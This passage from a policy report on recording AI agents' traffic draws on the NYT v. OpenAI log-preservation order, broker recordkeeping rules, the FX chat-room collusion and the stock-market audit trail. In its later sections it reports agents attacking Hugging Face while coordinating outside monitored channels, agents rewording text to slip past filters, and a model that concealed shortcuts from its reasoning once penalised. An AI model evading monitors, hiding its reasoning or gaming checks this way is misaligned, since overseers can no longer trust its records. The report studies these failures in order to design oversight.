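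OpenAI already stored tens of billions of conversations, partly so that users could look up their past chats. The dispute was about deleted and temporary chats, which OpenAI normally purges within 30 days of the user deleting or closing them. In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to stop the purging. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but asked OpenAI whether it could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous.

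The newspapers tried again in May, arguing that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of chats. On May 13, the court ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user or a privacy law required deletion.

Three days later, Judge Wang declined to reconsider. She worried that a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. If many people did this, the remaining chats, and any sample drawn from them, would show less copying than had taken place.

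OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the newspapers had no evidence of anyone doing this. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order anyway. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Wang had also asked for a way to test whether deleted chats differed from retained ones. At a hearing on May 27, she told both sides to pursue a method OpenAI had proposed. Such a test requires some of the deleted chats, which was a good reason to save a few weeks' worth but a weaker reason to save all of them indefinitely.

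### What the order covered and when it ended

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains which customers the order affected. The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Under a zero-data-retention contract, OpenAI never stores the customer's inputs or the model's replies.

| Service | Normal practice | Covered by the order? |
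|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | OpenAI purges deleted chats within 30 days | Yes |
| Standard API | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI stores nothing | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the retention period | No |

At the May hearing, Wang told OpenAI that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26, after 136 days.

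In October 2025 OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September, because the newspapers wanted it kept. The data probably goes back to April because chats that users deleted in the second half of that month were still awaiting removal when the order arrived. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

### OpenAI's objections

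OpenAI told the court that full compliance would take months of engineering time, but the exact time and cost are blacked out in the public version of its filing. The estimate also covered more work than OpenAI ended up doing. By early June, it was already saving text prompts and replies from consumer ChatGPT and the API, and Wang had limited the order to those records. Switching off deletion was apparently much easier than rebuilding the company's data systems, but the public filings don't show how much it cost.

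The privacy objection was stronger. OpenAI had promised users control over their chats, and people had relied on that promise when they wrote about illnesses, relationships and household budgets. The Decoder reported that some companies regarded the longer storage as a possible breach of contract by OpenAI. OpenAI kept the saved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. That reduced the risk of misuse, but users still could not have their chats deleted as promised.

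In a May 14 letter, OpenAI argued that the order required it to disregard legal, contractual and regulatory commitments. In a public statement, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but said only that it had to follow the law and that the newspapers' demand did not meet its privacy standards. Wang did not decide that question in either May order.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI could obey the order without violating the GDPR. The GDPR's exception for data that a company is legally required to keep covers only requirements under EU and member state law, not a US court order. OpenAI could have tried to rely on the exception for legal claims instead. A recording law that applied to a global service would create the same conflict unless it exempted foreign users or their governments agreed to it.

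### Why 20 million conversations

Both sides accepted that nobody could examine tens of billions of conversations. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The newspapers later sought 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

To support its approach to sampling, OpenAI had cited a similar case against Anthropic, where the court used Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

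n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of conversations needed, p is the expected share with the feature of interest, and e is the acceptable margin of error. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96.

OpenAI argued that the newspapers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the logs would have nothing to do with their claims. If the remaining 0.006% were all relevant, p would be 0.00006, and a sample of 10,000 would more likely than not contain no relevant conversations. Measuring the share to within a tenth of its value would require an e of 0.000006, for which the formula gives a sample of about 6.4 million conversations. A sample of 20 million would contain about 1,200 relevant conversations and reduce the margin to about 6% of the share. Measuring copying this rare would therefore justify a sample of millions of conversations, but not billions.

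### Removing names and the judges' view of privacy

OpenAI spent about two and a half months removing or masking names and other private details in the sample. It then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. On November 7, 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations. She held that OpenAI had not explained why users needed more protection than the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order, which restricts how the parties can use the evidence.

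OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and lost again in December (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). Wang had also relied on a third safeguard, the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)).

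The judges also said search results alone were not enough, because conversations that don't copy an article can still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without permission. For example, such conversations could show how people normally use ChatGPT. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*, Stein added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the option that least affects users' privacy.

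Critics thought the judges put too much trust in the removal of names. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* points out that researchers have often identified individuals from supposedly anonymous data. Chats are especially hard to anonymise, as Anna's message about her sister shows. The protective order and OpenAI's limits on copying and printing therefore mattered more than Wang's reasoning suggests, but they work only as long as everyone with access follows the rules.

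The newspapers, by contrast, complained that OpenAI had removed too much. They said it made about 19 billion automatic redactions in the sample, an average of 950 per conversation. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that these hid the names of news outlets and reporters, which the newspapers needed for their searches. Software can't easily distinguish a reporter's byline from a user's name, so anyone who removes personal details from agents' logs will face the same trade-off between protecting privacy and keeping the logs searchable.

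### The dispute in 2026

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block copied text. She put off ruling on the newspapers' request for sanctions (penalties for misconduct), according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In a longer request filed on July 9, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, continued deleting after the May 2025 order and replaced millions of the logs the plaintiffs had chosen for the sample. They also allege that OpenAI falsely told the court it could not search its logs for particular content, and that its witness contradicted this in April 2026. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

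OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. If the newspapers are right, regulators should be wary of a company's own estimate of how hard its logs are to search. In an earlier letter, the newspapers claimed that OpenAI had made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them (MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*). A law that let companies keep records without keeping them searchable might allow this.

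As of November 2, 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). It also appeared not to have ruled on the July request. OpenAI's list of events in the case doesn't include such a ruling, though it also omits the March order.

### Evidence for someone else's lawsuit

OpenAI stored chats so that people could return to them, and the newspapers wanted to use them to prove copyright infringement. The people who wrote the chats were not parties to the lawsuit. OpenAI had probably also used the 88 million older logs to develop its filter. According to the newspapers, it had searched two sets of conversations during that work, one of about 10 million and one of about 78 million, both with identifying details removed.

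A short retention period didn't prevent this, because the court could suspend deletion. The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, but it could have decided otherwise. Customers with zero-retention contracts were safer, because OpenAI had stored none of their data. A law requiring companies to log all agent traffic would remove that protection, and the travel company's logs could become evidence in a lawsuit between two airlines.

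The newspapers wanted the logs to find out whether ChatGPT itself was breaking the law, as an auditor might. A job applicant rejected by an agent might need the same legal power to obtain a helper agent's summary. So lawmakers shouldn't ban every new use of agents' logs. They could give people access to records of decisions about themselves, and require a court to consider a small sample before allowing access to other people's records.

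### How much agent traffic the order reached

Agents mostly reach models through the API, so the API's exemption matters more for them than the rules for consumer chats. If the travel company used OpenAI's standard API, OpenAI would have had to keep the text the company's harness sent to the model for the Lisbon booking, along with the replies. Under a zero-data-retention contract, OpenAI would have had nothing to keep and could not have served as a second writer.

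The newspapers' reasoning didn't fit the API well because, as OpenAI pointed out, API customers can't select individual logs for deletion and so couldn't hide particular requests. Wang still kept the API in the order. As a result, the order covered machine traffic with little apparent connection to the case, but exempted customers who had arranged for OpenAI to store nothing.

OpenAI's objection doesn't give the share of API traffic under zero-retention contracts, so it can't be used to calculate how much agent traffic the order missed. Companies that handle medical or financial data have the most reason to want such a contract, and their agents are among those an auditor would most want to check. Willison suggested that the order could push API customers towards other providers. A recording duty would therefore have to cover all providers and specify who keeps the record when the model provider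 doesn't.

Even without exemptions, the order would have missed much of agents' traffic. It covered the text customers exchanged with OpenAI's models, but not what the customers' tools did. It also did not cover OpenAI's internal tests, such as the ones in which agents attacked Hugging Face a year later.

### What a sample can answer

A random sample works well for measuring how often something happens. A regulator could use one to estimate how often booking agents exceed a traveller's price limit, without reading most travellers' messages. METR's random checks of the agents' message board worked the same way.

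A sample is less useful for tracing one incident. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would have a one in 1,000 chance of including any particular one. At that rate, METR could have expected to receive only one or two of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, too few to reconstruct the attack. Removing names and changing identifiers would also make it harder to match a conversation with another company's record.

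A sample's reliability also depends on the records and on who chooses from them. The newspapers' claim that OpenAI replaced some of the logs they chose remains unproven, but OpenAI's first selection for METR left out most of the relevant activity. A regulator should draw the sample itself from a list of entries whose fingerprints an outsider already holds. Companies could then keep a small random sample for long-term research after deleting the rest of the text.

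## Brokers' communications: recording rules, fines and rewording

US brokers must keep their business messages for at least three years under a rule first adopted in 1935 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. The rule closely resembles a general duty to record agent traffic because it covers the full text of what a firm sends and receives, whether or not anyone is under suspicion.

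The rule's main weakness has been that employees moved their conversations to private messaging apps. Their firms have paid more than $2 billion in SEC penalties since late 2021. Another weakness is that monitoring did not stop currency traders at large banks from colluding for years in chat rooms that their employers were recording.

### What Rule 17a-4 requires

Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires brokers to keep "originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent" that relate to their "business as such", including memos between their own offices. They must keep these records for three years, and the records must be easy to access for the first two. They must keep some core financial records, such as the daily lists of trades, for six years.

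The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises brokers under the SEC's oversight, applies the duty to email, instant messages, texts and chats (*2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). If a client texts a broker to sell 200 shares, the firm has to keep the text and the reply. It doesn't have to keep a text to the broker's sister about dinner. The rule also excludes most phone calls, because the only call recordings it covers are those that a separate law on certain derivatives requires.

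Until 2022, brokers had to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now keep an audit trail instead. Suppose a broker tells a client that a fund is "safe", and an employee later tries to change the stored message to "fairly safe". Unalterable storage would block the change. A system with an audit trail could allow it, but would have to record the time of the change and, where applicable, who made it. The firm would also have to be able to recreate the original message.

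Either method protects a stored message against hidden changes, as a hash chain with an outside witness does, but can't show that the broker told the client the truth or that every message reached the archive. The rule therefore also requires the system to check automatically that its storage process is complete and accurate. It further requires a backup or other protection against losing access.

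Those checks can fail even when nobody tries to evade them. In October 2025, FINRA fined Ally Invest $850,000 because technical errors had left more than 22 million business messages missing from its records, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. The fine came to about four cents per missing message, so a company weighing costs alone might not spend much to prevent such a loss.

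The broker keeps its own archive, and the rule doesn't require anyone else to record the messages, although clients and other firms usually have copies of what they sent and received. An outside company that stores the archive must promise regulators access to it. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, wants to abolish this requirement. Gibson Dunn reports that SIFMA argues cloud companies often can't access their customers' data independently, and that many refuse to sign.

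### Why the duty is workable

The rule applies to a limited number of licensed firms. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025) reports the SEC's estimate that about 3,298 active brokers spend an average of 254 hours a year each on Rule 17a-4. That is roughly six weeks of one person's work per firm, or about 840,000 hours a year across the industry. A large bank presumably spends far more than the average and a small broker far less.

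Each firm also knows who works for it. It can approve certain channels, give employees accounts on them and forbid business on any others. When an employee leaves, the firm still has the messages under that person's name.

Inspectors can ask for any stored record, and the firm must be ready to provide it immediately. FINRA advises firms to practise by requesting records from their storage companies as an inspector would. The SEC has called preserved records "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities law, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications*. A broker that loses its licence can't operate, so even a small one has a strong reason to cooperate.

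Most of these conditions are missing for agents in general. Anyone can download a model and run an agent on a laptop without a licence or inspections, and one harness can start hundreds of helper agents that run for a few minutes. A travel company could still create similar conditions by giving each of its agents an account and limiting it to recorded connections.

### The fines for private messaging

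In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage business $125 million because employees, including managers, had discussed business by personal text message and WhatsApp. The firm had kept none of these messages. The case began a series of investigations known as the off-channel sweep. "Off-channel" is the industry's term for business conducted outside approved systems.

In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC $1.1 billion. In August 2024 another 26 firms added nearly $400 million, according to Stark, Druehl and DeNault (2024), in *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications*. The last large group, of twelve firms, paid more than $63 million. One of them received a much smaller penalty because it had reported itself, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*.

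The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since October 2021, the start of its 2022 fiscal year, in an April 2026 statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The average is about $24 million per action. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, separately collected more than $1 billion.

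A firm's archive could not directly show this evasion, because the messages had never entered it. For the 2022 cases, the SEC's staff had firms collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of employees. METR similarly found the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts by comparing the transcripts with the message board, which was kept elsewhere.

An archive can still contain hints of unrecorded conversations. FINRA suggests looking for employees who suddenly write less on an approved channel, and for phrases that imply a conversation is moving elsewhere. A company could watch its agents in the same way. If two agents kept completing joint tasks but had stopped exchanging recorded messages, the company should find out how they were coordinating. This would not have helped with OpenAI's agents, because they had no recorded conversation to begin with.

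### The SEC's change of policy

The SEC's leadership changed in 2025, and the commission now disowns the sweep. In an April 2026 statement, it called the cases a misallocation of resources and said they had identified no direct harm to investors and produced no benefit for them. The penalties were large for failing to keep records, especially where nobody had shown fraud. But the argument about harm is partly circular, because a firm that lost its employees' messages also lost what an investor might have used to prove harm.

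Firms that settled early got little from the new policy. Cook and Ruppert report in *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* that the SEC gave the January 2025 group of firms much lighter terms. When some earlier firms asked for the same treatment, the SEC refused.

The duty itself remains in force. Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* quotes a court's response to the policy debate, which was that "as of now, the rules say what they say." Diamond and Sheridan report in *AI Prompts and Responses* that in February 2026 a federal court in Illinois ruled against Arete Wealth Management, which had argued that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and did not cover some of its employees' texts.

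FINRA has not followed the SEC's change of focus (Sullivan, 2026, *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*). The common failures in FINRA's 2026 report, published in December 2025, still included not keeping business texts and not checking whether employees were using unapproved apps. FINRA also criticised firms whose written policies were too general to tell employees which apps they could use.

The industry group SIFMA has asked the SEC to narrow the rule by exempting trivial messages, such as emojis and notes about running late, according to The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?* It also wants the SEC to protect firms that have a reasonable recordkeeping system but lose an individual item. The SEC had planned two proposals on recordkeeping for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the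 SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Neither proposal appeared to have been published by early December.

SIFMA's exemption for trivial messages would be risky if applied to agents. A person can usually tell whether "running late" matters, but a program would have to decide that before discarding the message. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack through requests to a package store, which a filter would probably have treated as routine.

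### How currency traders colluded on the record

Between 2013 and 2015, regulators investigated traders who had used chat rooms to manipulate exchange rates. Rule 17a-4 did not govern these chats, because a simple exchange of currencies is not a trade in securities, but the banks' systems had saved the chats anyway.

The traders' main target was the "fix", a reference rate that a benchmark provider calculated from trades in a one-minute window around 4 p.m. in London. Investment funds often ask a bank to exchange currency at whatever the fix turns out to be. The bank agrees before it knows the rate, so it can profit by pushing the rate in its favour.

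Suppose a bank has agreed to sell its clients €500 million at the fix. It buys the euros shortly before and during the window at an average of $1.3000, and its buying helps push the fix up to $1.3002. The clients pay $650.1 million for euros that cost the bank $650 million, so the bank earns $100,000. The clients would hardly notice the difference of two hundredths of a cent per euro. In one real case, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) put Citi's profit at $99,000.

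One bank's orders are often too small to move such a large market. In the chat rooms, traders from competing banks told each other whether they would be buying or selling at the fix, and how much. If most were buying, they could pass their orders to one trader, who then had a larger total to push the rate up with. A trader with orders to sell could trade with someone outside the group before the window opened, so that those sales did not offset the group's buying.

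American prosecutors found that one group, whose members called themselves "The Cartel", had conspired from December 2007 to January 2013. Some of the misconduct in the chat rooms took place after the banks knew that regulators were investigating the manipulation of Libor, an interest rate benchmark. Traders' messages were important evidence in that investigation. Knowing that their own messages were stored evidently did not deter the traders in the chat rooms.

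| Date | Authority | Banks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | FCA | Citi, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS, UBS | £1.1 billion (about $1.7 billion) |
| November 2014 | CFTC | The same five | More than $1.4 billion |
| November 2014 | US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan | $950 million |
| November 2014 | Swiss regulator FINMA | UBS | 134 million francs |
| May 2015 | US Department of Justice | Barclays, Citi, JPMorgan, RBS | More than $2.5 billion |
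| May 2015 | Federal Reserve | Six banks | More than $1.8 billion |
| May 2015 | FCA, CFTC and New York's financial regulator | Barclays | About $1.3 billion |

The penalties totaled roughly $10 billion. The four banks in the Department of Justice's case pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros. Investigators got an unusually clear account from the chats, because the traders had written down what they intended to do and often congratulated each other afterwards. Several banks also held copies of the same conversation, so if one bank had altered its copy, comparing it with the others would have revealed the change.

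In 2018 a New York jury acquitted three former traders from the group, even though it had seen the chats. A transcript can show what people wrote but leave open to dispute whether they agreed to break the law. The same dispute could arise over agents that exchange prices and then charge customers the same amount.

### What the banks' monitoring missed

The FCA found that the banks had relied mainly on managers in the trading business to notice problems, and that some of those managers knew about the misconduct or took part in it. The banks had general rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but gave currency traders too little training and guidance on how those rules applied to their work. The CFTC criticised the banks for not adequately assessing the risks of letting traders influence a benchmark from which they could profit.

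Reading the messages alone might not have been enough to recognise manipulation, because traders have legitimate reasons to discuss the market with other banks, for example to find someone to trade with. A reviewer would have had to match a message sent at 3:45 p.m. with the bank's client orders, its trades around 4 p.m. and the movement of the rate. The banks held most of these records, but in separate systems.

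Traders' slang made their messages harder to monitor. According to the FCA, they described gathering orders before the fix as giving someone "ammo", and getting rid of opposing orders as "clearing the decks". A search for "manipulate" or "fix the price" would have missed both, though a search for "cartel" might well have led a reviewer to the right people. After the scandal broke, several banks barred traders from chat rooms shared with competitors, which was easier than working out what every message meant.

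### Phrase lists and their false alarms

Many brokers check stored messages with a phrase list, sometimes called a lexicon. A compliance team chooses phrases that could indicate misconduct, such as "guaranteed return", "delete this" or the name of an unapproved app. A program searches every message for them and puts the messages that match in a queue for people to read.

Matching words against a list is cheap and easy to explain to an inspector, but it produces many false alarms because it doesn't take account of what a sentence means. "We can never offer a guaranteed return" contains the words "guaranteed return", and so does an illegal promise. If a firm prints such a warning at the bottom of each email, the program flags every email unless someone writes an exception.

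False alarms are hard to avoid when misconduct is rare. Suppose a firm sends a million messages in a month and 100 of them are improper. The table shows the arithmetic with invented rates and an assumed review time of one minute per alert.

| | Phrase list | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Improper messages caught | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Share of innocent messages flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| False alarms | About 20,000 | About 2,000 |
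| Alerts that are correct | 1 in 668 | 1 in 30 |
| Reading time | 334 hours | 35 hours |

Even a list that wrongly flags only 2% of innocent messages leaves a reviewer with hundreds of false alarms for every real case. After a few days, reviewers tend to close alerts without much thought and may dismiss a real case. A firm can shorten the list to save time, but then it catches even less.

FINRA recommends revising the list often and adapting it to the firm's business. It has also found firms that searched only in English although their employees dealt with clients in other languages. Such fixes are sensible, but a list can contain only expressions that someone has thought of, so employees can evade it by rewording their messages. An employee who writes "let's continue in the usual place" conveys the same thing as one who names the app. If all the wrongdoers in the example reworded their messages,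 the list would catch none of them and still produce about 20,000 false alarms.

Employees often reword messages by accident because they develop shorthand with their colleagues. An AI model can deliberately and easily express one request in hundreds of ways, and an agent that learned which messages a filter blocked could keep rewording until one passed. Dai and colleagues saw something similar when their AI model learned to get false entries past a checking program by repeating genuine sentences from a log.

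### What language models add

A language model should be considerably better than a phrase list for this kind of task. It can read a message in context, so it can tell a warning about guaranteed returns from a promise of them, and recognise that "the usual place" probably means a channel the firm doesn't record. It can also work in many languages.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the two methods on brokers' real messages, probably because firms can't publish their clients' correspondence. Companies that sell monitoring software have an interest in reporting good results.

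Research on agents' logs offers some evidence. The language model that alerted Hugging Face to the July 2026 attack also had to find a few real cases among many false alarms. But one of METR's AI analysts failed to make clear that a harmless-looking description was deceptive, so harmless wording can mislead language models too.

False alarms also remain a problem. The best model in Dai and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs. Detecting a subtle alteration in a long log is harder than recognising an illegal promise in an email, so the rate doesn't carry over directly to emails. At 5%, however, a million messages would produce 50,000 false alarms, more than the phrase list produced in the example.

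A firm could combine the methods. A language model could read everything and pass suspicious conversations to a second, more expensive check that also looks at orders and trades. People would then read only the most serious cases. The firm would still need to give reviewers a random sample of the messages the model classified as harmless, to find out what it was missing.

Monitors that read for meaning can also fail when a developer uses their results to train the agent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes an example from one training run, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning.

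The model's open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The model need not have planned any deception. Training favours behaviour that draws fewer penalties, and staying silent about a shortcut would have been one way to avoid them. The currency traders used slang more deliberately, but the effect on the record was similar. A company that wants useful logs should therefore keep the monitor's findings out of the agent's training and use them instead to correct the task or restrict the agent's access.

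Text written by a model can carry meaning that a human reader does not see, so a complete transcript of two agents is weaker evidence of what they told each other than a transcript of two people would be. It is still useful because it can be compared with records of what the agents did, such as payments, file changes or trades, which may contradict a harmless-sounding conversation.

### Whether an agent's messages are brokers' records

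Financial firms are adopting agents before regulators have decided which of the agents' messages Rule 17a-4 covers. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, cites a June survey by KPMG in which 51% of banks were testing agents. Neither the SEC nor FINRA had said by then whether a prompt, the text a person or program sends to a model, counts as a record.

Diamond and Sheridan set out the legal arguments for and against requiring brokers to keep prompts. A prompt may be just an instruction to software, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, which firms don't normally keep. The rule also covers only a broker's "business as such", which may not include drafting an internal policy. On the other side, prompts often look like messages to a colleague, and they go to an outside company whose staff may be able to read them. They can also show how a firm reached a decision.

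The last argument is the strongest, given the rule's purpose. Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who has ChatGPT write the firm's procedure for checking employees' trades, and the procedure lacks important elements. Without a record of the prompts, an inspector can't tell whether the officer asked for the right things and got a poor answer, or never asked for them.

Both sides of this debate discuss a person using a chatbot, but messages between agents raise further questions. For example, a broker's agent might ask a data company's agent for a firm's latest results, have a helper check whether a fund suits a client, and then write to the client.

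| Message | Probable status under Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|
| Agent to client | A record, as if an employee had written it |
| Agent to the data company's agent | Probably a record, because the broker sends it to another business |
| Agent to its helper | Unclear; it resembles both an internal memo and a step inside a program |

FINRA's existing advice largely covers the first row. Under it, firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system produced them, and they must keep a chatbot's exchanges with investors. The third row matters most for an audit, because the helper's answer may explain why the agent recommended an unsuitable fund. The broker is also least likely to have a second writer for that exchange.

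FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). It warned that multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace, and that agents may go beyond what their users authorised. FINRA said firms may want to store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, but none of this is compulsory.

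FINRA executive Ruppert repeated the position in January 2026 in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post describing agents that firms are beginning to explore, including some that carry out trades and others that look for market manipulation. Ruppert states that the post creates no new requirements and leaves the existing ones in place. Even so, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that strong logging is becoming a basic expectation.

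PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that by August neither regulator had adopted retention rules specific to AI. Securities lawyers and compliance executives on a panel it covered said that the ordinary duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The SEC's examination priorities for 2026 include checking whether firms describe their AI accurately, according to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*. Examiners could hardly check a firm's description of an agent without some record of what the agent did.

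FINRA addressed AI agents again in its report for 2027. It wants firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

Saurack reports that lawyers are telling firms to treat logs of prompts and outputs as business records before any rule requires it. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper compromise, in which some firms leave employees' exchanges with an AI assistant in the ordinary office software and keep them for longer, without moving them to unalterable storage. These firms would have records to show an inspector, though possibly not in the required form.

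Diana and colleagues think most firms accept the risk for internal uses and concentrate on uses that involve customers. They also point out that banning a tool because its messages are hard to archive can lead employees to use unapproved ones, which is how the messaging-app cases began. Firms have more control over agents than over employees' phones, because an agent can reach only the systems its operator connects it to. But the Hugging Face attack showed that this control depends on the operator closing routes it didn't intend to open.

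BNY, a large US bank, has gone further than most in treating agents like staff. Saurack reports that it has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login and a human manager responsible for its training and quality. A log can therefore link an action to a particular agent and the person who answers for it, which is one of the conditions that make Rule 17a-4 workable. However, another agent could steal the login, and the log would then name the wrong one.

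SIFMA, by contrast, wants the SEC to exclude AI-generated transcripts of meetings from the recording duty, arguing that they aren't true communications. That is reasonable where the transcript only repeats what people said aloud, because the rule wouldn't have required a recording of the meeting. But it would be a mistake to exempt everything an AI system writes. If an agent reads the transcript and buys shares because of it, the transcript helps explain the trade.

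Diamond and Sheridan doubt that the current SEC would seek large penalties from a firm that doesn't keep its prompts, but they warn that a later administration might. If that happens, a broker can change its policy but can't recover the messages its agents have already exchanged and deleted.

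## The US stock market's record of every order

Brokers and exchanges in the United States report nearly every order for stocks and listed options, including orders that never lead to a trade, to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Programs send most of the orders, so the CAT is a close precedent for recording a whole industry's machine traffic.

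The exchanges finished the system in July 2024, fourteen years after the SEC proposed it. Its first budget for 2025 was more than four times the SEC's original estimate of the yearly cost. The SEC has since ended the collection of investors' names and approved large cost cuts. In November 2026, it proposed to run the system itself.

### From the flash crash to a working database

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 600 points in five minutes (Newsday, *New rule demands improved stock tracking*, 2012). No regulator then had a single record of orders across all the exchanges. FINRA had an audit trail for some stocks, the options exchanges had another, and regulators asked brokers for much of the rest. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as slow, complex and prone to error, partly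 because they often shared no field for matching records.

Twenty days after the flash crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which called for a single audit trail. It adopted the rule in July 2012, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and run the audit trail together. They submitted a plan in 2014, and the SEC approved it in November 2016. Their first contractor, Thesys, missed deadlines, and in 2019 they replaced it with a subsidiary of FINRA. Brokers began reporting in phases in 2020.

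Agent protocols change too fast for a project on this schedule. The current version of MCP will be eight months old when the next one appears. At that rate, developers would release about eighteen versions of MCP in twelve years, the time it took to get from Rule 613 to a finished database.

### One order and its six reports

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each. The exchange finds sellers for 600, and the investor cancels the rest. The times and identifiers in this table are invented.

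| Time | Event | Who reports it | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker accepts the order | Broker | A17 |
| 10:00:00.040 | Broker sends it to the exchange | Broker | A17, R52 |
| 10:00:00.041 | Exchange receives it | Exchange | R52, X90 |
| 10:00:00.300 | 600 shares trade at $20 | Exchange | X90 |
| 10:00:09.000 | Broker asks to cancel the other 400 | Broker | A17 |
| 10:00:09.001 | Exchange cancels them | Exchange | X90 |

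The broker calls the order A17 in its own system and attaches R52 when it sends the order on. The exchange reports that it received R52 and now calls the order X90. The CAT can use R52 to link A17 to X90, even though neither firm used the other's number. It then gives the whole chain a single identifier. The plan calls this a "daisy chain".

No firm in the chain has to know a request's whole route. In the Lisbon booking, the travel agent could attach one number to the fare request, and the airline's agent could attach a different one to any request it passed on. This would also reduce the privacy risk of a single shared identifier, because only someone with the records from each link could follow the request from end to end.

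Firms also have to synchronize their clocks. The SEC's November proposal would require most business clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual orders would have to stay within one second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day.

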